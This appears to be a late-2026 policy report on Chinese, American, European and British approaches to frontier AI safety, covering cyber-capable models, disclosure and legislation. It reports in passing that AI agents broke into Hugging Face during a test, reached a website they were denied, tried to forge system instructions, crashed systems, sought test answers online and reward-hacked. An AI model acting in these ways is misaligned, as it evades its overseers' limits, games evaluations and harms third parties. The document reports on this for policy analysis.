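Z.AI introduced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but withheld its weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI wrote on the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Axios reported that Z.AI had deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, so only the speed of its progress can have been a surprise.

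CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, probably had the greatest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model when it came out. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5 (83.8%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%). It trailed both at turning flaws into working attacks, although its score on one such test had risen from 24.4% to 54.4%.

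Z.AI published the weights on 28 August. The licence requires some large companies that sell access to the model to undergo a security review by Z.AI, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026). This gives Z.AI some influence over commercial hosts, but not over criminals who ignore the licence. The need for powerful hardware, which KIberblick called a brutal hurdle, will stop more amateurs than the licence will, but an organised group could rent the hardware.

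Two weeks gave defenders little time to fix flaws. Working with Chinese security teams, Z.AI had used its systems to find 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, but only 53 of them were public at the launch, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The others stayed confidential while Z.AI notified the projects. When the weights came out, anyone able to run the model could search for the same flaws, and many maintainers may not have repaired them by then.

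*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary hold with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. A registration requirement can stay in place for as long as the danger lasts. Z.AI's delay could have been as effective only if two weeks of extra safety work had made the model acceptable to release, and users can undo much of that work with further training. The delay still set a useful precedent, because a company that depends partly on open releases publicly accepted that a model's capability can be a reason to wait.

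### Kimi K3.1 Pro: less skill at hacking

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. When it announced the model in October, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning while keeping general programming skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

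K3.1 Pro failed 19% of tasks with Moonshot's data filtering and 9.5% without it, so Moonshot gave up some real ability. The comparison is a good one because the two versions differed mainly in this safety measure. K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor at hacking, so the filtering slowed the growth of a dangerous skill but did not stop it. Shanghai AI Laboratory's report on SafeWork-R1 did not include such a comparison.

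Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard judges a model by how it compares with the best one available rather than by the harm it could do. If an American company released a stronger hacking model, Moonshot could match it with open weights and still meet the standard. Attackers gain less from a new model when a better one is already within reach, but the best American models are available only under supervision, while an open model with the same abilities would be available to everyone.

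Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November. It announced its limits about a week after Beijing proposed banning exports of AI that writes and alters malicious code. It may therefore have been preparing for the rules as well as protecting the public.

### ByteDance's safety department

Chinese developers have usually treated safety as part of their general compliance work. In October 2026 Seed, the AI research unit of TikTok's owner ByteDance, set up a separate department for alignment and preparedness. Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* describes it as reportedly the first such department at a leading Chinese AI laboratory. The department took over Seed's responsible-AI team and some of the people who worked on its chat models. Its tasks include making agents safer, writing rules for how models should behave, and preventing models from helping with chemical, biological,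 radiological and nuclear weapons.

Seed began recruiting ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. It promised the team computing power and other resources comparable to those of the teams that build its models, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. If ByteDance keeps that promise, it will address one of Zhou Bowen's main complaints, that safety researchers get too little computing power, but outsiders can't easily check whether it does.

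The department's head reports directly to Wu Yonghui, who runs Seed. This gives safety staff access to the person in charge of the models, who is also responsible for making them competitive. Seed's staff reportedly see safety as a core ability that determines whether customers can use a model on a large scale. That should give Seed a strong commercial reason to prevent agents from deleting files or leaking data, because customers notice these failures. It has less commercial reason to address dangers that no customer would see before a disaster.

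Signing a safety pledge requires much less of a company than setting up a safety department. In December 2024, 17 companies signed a general pledge, and in February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed safety commitments for AI agents under the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The Future of Life Institute's index gave developers with no framework of their own some credit for signing such commitments, but one reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". CAICT manages the alliance, and its test results from later in 2026 suggest that the agent commitments had not yet changed much.

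### What the companies disclose

Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, asked whether the public would ever learn of an incident like the Hugging Face one if it happened in China. Many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests, and he doubted that they would voluntarily disclose something worse. Rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

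Colville points out that American law doesn't generally require public disclosure either. But news has more ways to get out in the United States. Hugging Face, the victim, told the world about the OpenAI agents before OpenAI published an account. In China the victim would also report to the authorities, and Colville notes that public information about emergencies has declined under Xi. He also criticises Chinese laboratories for having no whistleblower policies, though most Western companies are little better. The Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published such a policy.

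Beijing also controls how companies and researchers disclose software flaws. Z.AI set up a public ledger of flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, and said it listed only those already public. The ledger later disappeared from Z.AI's website, where the company now says it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Colville takes this as a sign that even a company that wants to be open depends on the government's permission. Publishing through a state database lets the authorities decide what appears and when. Some delay is normal everywhere, because it gives maintainers time to repair the software, but users abroad cannot tell whether a flaw is being held back for repairs or deliberately concealed.

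Technical papers are the best remaining source. Most of what they reveal concerns reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a high score without doing the task properly. In 2016, for example, an agent that OpenAI researchers had trained to play a boat-racing game circled a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race. In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team concluded that reward hacking is inevitable when developers train a model for a long time towards an imperfect goal, and that it can't be patched.

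Colville compared what the companies had published in 2026:

- DeepSeek disclosed the most. Its model reached an outside website after the developers had denied it access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. In a recent paper, co-written by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek calls the behaviour of agents "untrustworthy", as Thorbecke reports.
- Xiaomi and Z.AI both reported agents that used the network access available to them to look for answers outside a test.
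- Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during early tests, but not that the model tended to leave its sandbox in search of answers.
- MiniMax described reward hacking in mathematical proofs and realistic chatbots, and nothing about sandbox escapes.

No Chinese company has reported that a model broke out of a properly secured sandbox or attacked anyone else's systems. Colville found no evidence of either from outside testers. Chinese agents may have done less harm than American ones because they are less capable, or their developers may not have disclosed incidents.

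DeepSeek's place on the list seems at odds with its grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, which gave it a D- for sharing information and an F overall. The Institute mostly looked for standing policies, such as a published description of how a model should behave, while Colville looked for admissions of what had gone wrong. A company can admit problems in a research paper without having a policy that requires it to do so again.

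Li Xiaojian of Fangcun partly answered the charge of secrecy by telling Global Times that outside researchers have limited access to the inner workings of closed models, while open weights give them more to examine. Once the weights are public, the developer can't easily hide a dangerous ability or stop an outsider from publishing a bad result.

But open weights don't contain a record of the training. Nobody could tell from downloading a DeepSeek model that an earlier version had brought down the company's systems. Developers also release weights only after they have finished a model and decided to publish it, while the Hugging Face attack took place during a test of an OpenAI model. Outside checks on open weights can therefore replace some of a company's safety testing, but not its incident reports.

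### Different safeguards, no slower training

Chinese developers' safeguards vary widely, though all of these companies leave more to the regulator than the leading American companies do. ByteDance is building a permanent safety department, and Moonshot gave up some of a model's ability for safety before releasing it. Z.AI postponed a release but later went ahead with it. DeepSeek has described its failures in detail but had published no safety framework by June. MiniMax has disclosed the least.

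The companies are much more alike in how fast they develop models. Z.AI put more computing power into training GLM-5.3 even as the model's hacking skills grew faster than expected, and Moonshot described K3.1 Pro as its most capable model in its size class. The safeguards affected who could use a model, when its weights were released or how well it performed at one dangerous skill, but none held back a developer's next model. In this respect, the companies are closer to the development-first argument than to Zeng's wish to go slower.

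ByteDance's own wording is closer to Zhou's 45° line. On its recruitment page, ByteDance Seed invites researchers to advance "model capabilities and safety in tandem". The department is too new to show whether safety will keep up with capabilities. ByteDance can also choose the tests by which it measures both, which is the usual difficulty with Zhou's law.

Z.AI's position on safety is the hardest to classify. According to Colville, its founder, Tang Jie, has said that the company is aiming for superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. On 30 September Zeng wrote in *Study Times*, a newspaper of the Central Party School, that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligence until its controllability is certain, and that people must stay involved in any self-improvement. He could still publish this two weeks after state newspapers had attacked the American calls for a slowdown. A company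 with Tang's goal could accept Zeng's second condition and continue its work for years. To meet the first, Z.AI would have to decide in advance which test results would make it stop, and as of June it had not published a framework that could contain such a rule.

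## How the Chinese positions compare with those in the United States and Europe

Z.AI had published no safety framework by June 2026. Since January, California has required the largest developers to publish one, according to *United States*, a survey of the new rules by the lawyer Tam. The US federal government has no such law. President Trump, members of Congress and the heads of the American laboratories disagree with one another about the pace of development as sharply as any of them disagrees with Beijing. The European Union and Britain have taken other approaches.

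The table gives the positions as of early December 2026. The Chinese column describes the government's positions, since Zhou Bowen, Chen Yixin and Zeng Yi hold different views.

| | Chinese government | Trump administration | Three bills in Congress | Leading American laboratories | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that come first | Political content and state security; loss of control is rising | Losing to China; hacking | Catastrophic harm, models that escape | Hacking, biological weapons, AI that builds AI | Weapons, hacking, loss of control, manipulation | Threats to national security |
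| Who may delay a release | The CAC, for public services | Officials, by request or export control | The Commerce Department | The developer | The European Commission | The developer |
| Limits on capability | None; a draft bans some exports | None | Possible under one bill | Anthropic and OpenAI propose them | None | None |
| Outside testing | Required mainly for content | Voluntary audits | Required | Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Expected for the riskiest models | A state institute, by agreement |
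| Disclosure | Incidents go to the authorities | Left to the companies | Incident reports | Varies by company | Training summaries public; incidents go to officials | The institute publishes some findings |
| Public objection | Experts, within limits | Open, including lawsuits | Open, including elections | Staff speak out and resign | Open | Open |

### What the Trump administration says and does

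WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that on 14 September Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) adds that he values the industry for its role in global competition and in driving the stock market.

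Trump's answer to the demand for rules is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that six companies signed on 29 September. The same day, he ordered officials to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. American officials who follow the order now use the term even for an ordinary chatbot, while Zeng reserves it for machines beyond human understanding.

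The signatories promised to monitor their models, check their own controls and hire outside auditors, an arrangement Trump calls self-policing. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed on 3 December that each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of the year, and that a board committee should meet to review compliance by 31 January 2027.

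His officials have gone well beyond it. In June Trump asked developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners". The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* describes the review as voluntary only in name. The same month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from the public, and the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) called this an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight. The department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

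Both governments have kept finished AI products from the public, but neither stopped a company from training its next model. The CAC held back chatbots in 2023 mainly because of the text they might produce, while Washington seems to have acted because of what the new models could do to computer networks. The Chinese regulator published its rules, so companies could read them before applying. In the United States, members of both parties questioned the powers the government used, and a legal technology firm sued the government over the intervention. Chinese developers have clearer rules but much less chance of challenging them.

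The administration has also opposed state safety laws. In February the White House told a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill requiring published safety plans and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate.

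Trump has been less consistent on China than his slogans or the Chinese editorials suggest. His administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted the H200 shipments. Still, a government determined to contain China might not have approved the sales, and Amodei had asked for the opposite.

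### Three bills, none of them law

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas a House draft in June proposed suspending state rules on model development for three years.

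The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three. It contains no binding federal safety standards, and independent organisations would check the companies. Representative Lori Trahan has been revising it, so far without formal support from Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-wrote the original. The November changes add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, according to Lau and colleagues.

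Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the administration's present practice into law. The act is the American proposal closest to what the CAC does with chatbots, although the tests would look for different things.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The act is also the only one that directly addresses the pace of development. CAISI, the government's testing centre, could require a company to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, such as computing power, and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and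 colleagues point out that CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on capability growth needs an agreed measure of capability, so it would face the same difficulty as Zhou's 45° line. A limit on computing power is easier to check but restricts capabilities less reliably, because a better training method can produce a stronger model from the same chips. No Chinese rule or official draft limits training in either way.

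*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. One of its three sponsors, Celeste Maloy of Utah, is a Republican. The proposal's weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in the spring of 2027, most measures would begin in late 2028. In September 2026, Amodei feared that a dangerous swarm of agents might be 6 to 12 months away, which would be before those measures began.

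Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a bill through the House on their own, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. They would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Whether a strict law passes therefore depends heavily on Trump, or on how many Republicans will defy him.

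The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. The company must also offer the system to others, and an incident is reportable only if it happens outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports these terms alongside the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which used an unreleased model during an internal test. The bill's current definitions might well exclude that attack, even though it prompted the bill. China's 2023 measures similarly do not cover a model that nobody has offered to the public.

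Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence, which their summary defines to include systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Zeng calls a machine that matches people artificial general intelligence and regards it as a useful tool. The American ban would therefore cover systems less capable than the ones he fears most.

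### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

In his November outline, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises them:

- Companies would assess risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
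- Outside evaluators would have access like an employee's, on the model of bank supervision.
- A much more capable model could not help build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.
- Regulators would block models that passed certain capability thresholds without equivalent improvements in safety.

The last principle is very close to the AI-45° Law. Amodei also names no threshold and leaves that task to a qualified agency. Unlike Zhou's 2024 paper, his version includes a regulator that can say no.

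The waiting period would also use up some of the lead over China that Amodei wants to protect. A six-month lead would be gone after two 90-day waits if American companies stopped all work on new models during each one. In practice they would lose less, because older models could continue the work. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls the delay an experiment, not a permanent commitment, and Anthropic itself decides when it ends.

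Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. The November outline goes considerably further and includes a power to block training, but critics still find it too weak. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes Amodei to assume that careful operation and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, and doubts that they can. Casar responded to the outline by repeating his demand for a ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

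On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed instead that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise a limit only when they can show adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower.

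Two rivals could at least compute perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, on the same passages. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards reinforcement learning. Z.AI's experience supports him, because GLM-5.3 became strong at hacking by practising in controlled environments, and a limit on perplexity might not have detected the change.

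The laboratories have gone further on outside testing than on limits. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR, the evaluation group, access much like that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The organisations work within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Evaluators at both companies can see a model before release, which almost no outsider can do in China, but a company that found them inconvenient could end the arrangement when it mattered most. Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for compulsory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

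### Duties in Europe, tests in Britain

The European Union's AI Act already sets binding duties for general-purpose models. They have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

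Every developer has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, names four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It generally calls for independent evaluators to take part. The Commission can also test a model itself and, if necessary, restrict it or take it off the market.

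These duties apply to Chinese developers who offer their models in Europe, and open weights do not exempt a model with systemic risk. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly the largest amount ChinaTalk attributed to any released Chinese model in October, would exceed the European threshold but fall well below the 10²⁶ operations in both China's draft export rules and the FRONTIER Act. A Chinese company could therefore owe European officials a risk assessment that neither Beijing nor, if the bill passed, Washington would require.

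The EU's reporting duty is weaker than it looks. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public code library, and has not said whether it told European officials about a June breach of an Australian health portal. Legal uncertainty may partly explain this. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a model that escapes its test environment and harms nobody may not count. Reports also go to officials, not the public. Alex Colville's worry that Chinese incidents might stay between a company and the authorities therefore applies to some extent in the EU, although European journalists are freer to find out about them.

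The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so, like the CAC's rules, it does little about a company that uses an unreleased model to build the next one. It also sets no upper limit on capability. Training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations brings duties but is not prohibited.

Britain has relied more on research than on regulation. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and has no power to block their release. In July 2024 the government promised to put requirements on the makers of the most powerful models. In February 2025 it replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security" and said the institute would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or free speech. The institute still studies loss of control, so "security" in its name, like the Chinese word *anquan*, covers both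 accidents and deliberate attacks.

Europe and America are not moving uniformly towards stricter rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that international meetings have shifted their focus from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption, but that some agreement is forming around published safety frameworks. The Chinese companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in July had no published frameworks, and this is probably the easiest gap for them to close.

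### Positions that cross borders

Zhou and Amodei agree on much of the engineering. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether its developers will hold it back when something seems wrong. Zhou's programme is also based on the first two, from safety training to inspecting a model's reasoning. They differ on holding models back, since Zhou has asked mainly for more investment in safety, while Amodei now wants regulators to be able to stop a training run.

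Zeng has more in common with Sanders than with either of them. The two appeared together on a panel in April 2026, where Zeng said that nobody has scientific evidence of a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. The remark is in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. But Zeng would allow superintelligence once people could be certain of controlling it, whereas the Sanders–Casar ban is permanent.

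Chen's position is closest to that of American officials who describe AI as a race that one side must win. He and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent both treat the other country's lead as a danger in itself, and both conclude that their own side should build faster. Chen also worries about political rumours at home, a concern the US government does not share. Chinese state newspapers and the White House both reject pacing, each objecting to the part of Amodei's plan that would favour the other country.

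The most promising overlap concerns AI that builds AI. TC260 calls for vigilance about it, Xue Lan wants to avoid a cycle without human engineers, and Zeng wants people to stay involved. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require human oversight, and Amodei would impose a waiting period. The American proposals include a means of enforcement, which the Chinese positions so far lack, but no American proposal is law. Until one is, a Chinese official can reasonably ask why Beijing should restrict its companies first.

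### Who can object

An Anthropic researcher resigned in September and said publicly that AI could "kill us all in a decade", WLRN reported. In June, 203 lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the proposed freeze on state AI laws. More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote in November. The retreat from overriding state laws suggests that such objections have an effect, but they have not yet produced a federal safety law.

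In China, scientists can warn about superintelligence, but no one can campaign against an official AI policy or vote out the people responsible for it. This matters for safety as well as freedom, because if the leadership misjudges a danger, experts have to persuade it from inside the system.

American protections have gaps too. Connecticut has passed rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, but the federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers has not become law. Employees often know best what happens inside a laboratory, so both countries depend on people who may lose their jobs for speaking out, though those in the United States can at least go to a newspaper.

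### Two readings of Beijing's intentions

Western readers disagree about how seriously to take Chinese statements on AI safety. MIRI's July 2026 memo takes a hopeful view, concluding from public remarks by officials and scientists that China has consistently signalled willingness to engage on global governance. Besides Xi's July speech, it quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned at Davos in January 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. In 2023 China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that mankind must be able to press a stop button at critical moments.

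The memo's quotations have sources that anyone can check, and they go back to well before the current dispute. They show that loss of control is an acceptable subject at the top of the Chinese government. They are weaker evidence of what Beijing would sign. Nobody in the memo promises to slow Chinese development, and five of its twelve entries come from scholars or from CnAISDA, which the memo calls China's own AI safety institute, although Singer and colleagues found no staff or budget there. The memo also doesn't mention that Xi used the same speech to urge countries to seize a historic opportunity and encourage open source. Such omissions are to be expected, since the memo was meant to collect promising signals.

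The firmest agreement between China and the United States is the one Xi and President Biden reached in November 2024, that AI should not control nuclear weapons. But even here, neither country can easily check whether the other is complying. Sun Chenghao writes that nuclear systems are too sensitive for much transparency in the near term (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection from Tsinghua University).

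Fellows of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, made the sceptical case three days before the September summit (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues 2026, *AI Safety*). Kevin Allison sees no realistic path to an AI agreement. He says the two sides define risk differently and that Beijing's overriding concern is to protect the Party. At best, he expected a working group, a hotline or a framework for future talks. James Lewis says China has not really followed through on any of its past commitments to the United States, and Elly Rostoum considers a mid-2010s deal between the two countries to stop hacking each other effectively dead.

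These are experts' judgements drawn from past dealings, and the article gives little detail to test them by. Lewis does not name the commitments he means or say that any concerned AI. The hacking deal is a better precedent because, like a deal on AI, it was a promise about software that each side could break in secret. Allison's view of Beijing's priorities fits Chen's article well but fits TC260's latest framework less well, because the framework warns about models that deceive their testers. His forecast for the summit was sound, since it produced talk of a new dialogue but no agreement between the presidents to slow down.

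CEPA's fellows do not all agree. Emily Otto thinks the United States and China both have an interest in controlling AI, because self-improving systems could carry out imprecise instructions in catastrophic ways. She wants the United States to set an example by forbidding laboratories to fully automate their research. Rostoum sees little willingness to cooperate in either Washington or Beijing.

MIRI and CEPA are partly answering different questions. China may be sincerely willing to talk, as MIRI's quotations suggest, and still unwilling to accept limits at a particular summit. Relying on leaders' statements would also mislead anyone comparing China with the United States. China sounds more cautious because Xi speaks of preventing loss of control, while Trump speaks of a hoax. Yet in June Trump's officials took two models off the market over their capabilities, and in July Chinese regulators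 let Moonshot publish the weights of Kimi K3.

A third kind of evidence comes from unofficial talks on AI and security, of which Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds since October 2019. Xiao Qian, who helps run the Tsinghua centre, reports that many experts on both sides share concerns, including loss of control. She also warns that as AI systems become more autonomous, one country may mistake the other's malfunction for an attack, even if both governments act in good faith. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no orders to do so, but if they had broken into a Chinese company, it might not have believed that. A channel for explaining such an incident quickly would be useful even if CEPA's sceptics are right about everything else, and it is among the modest steps Allison thought the two governments might agree on.
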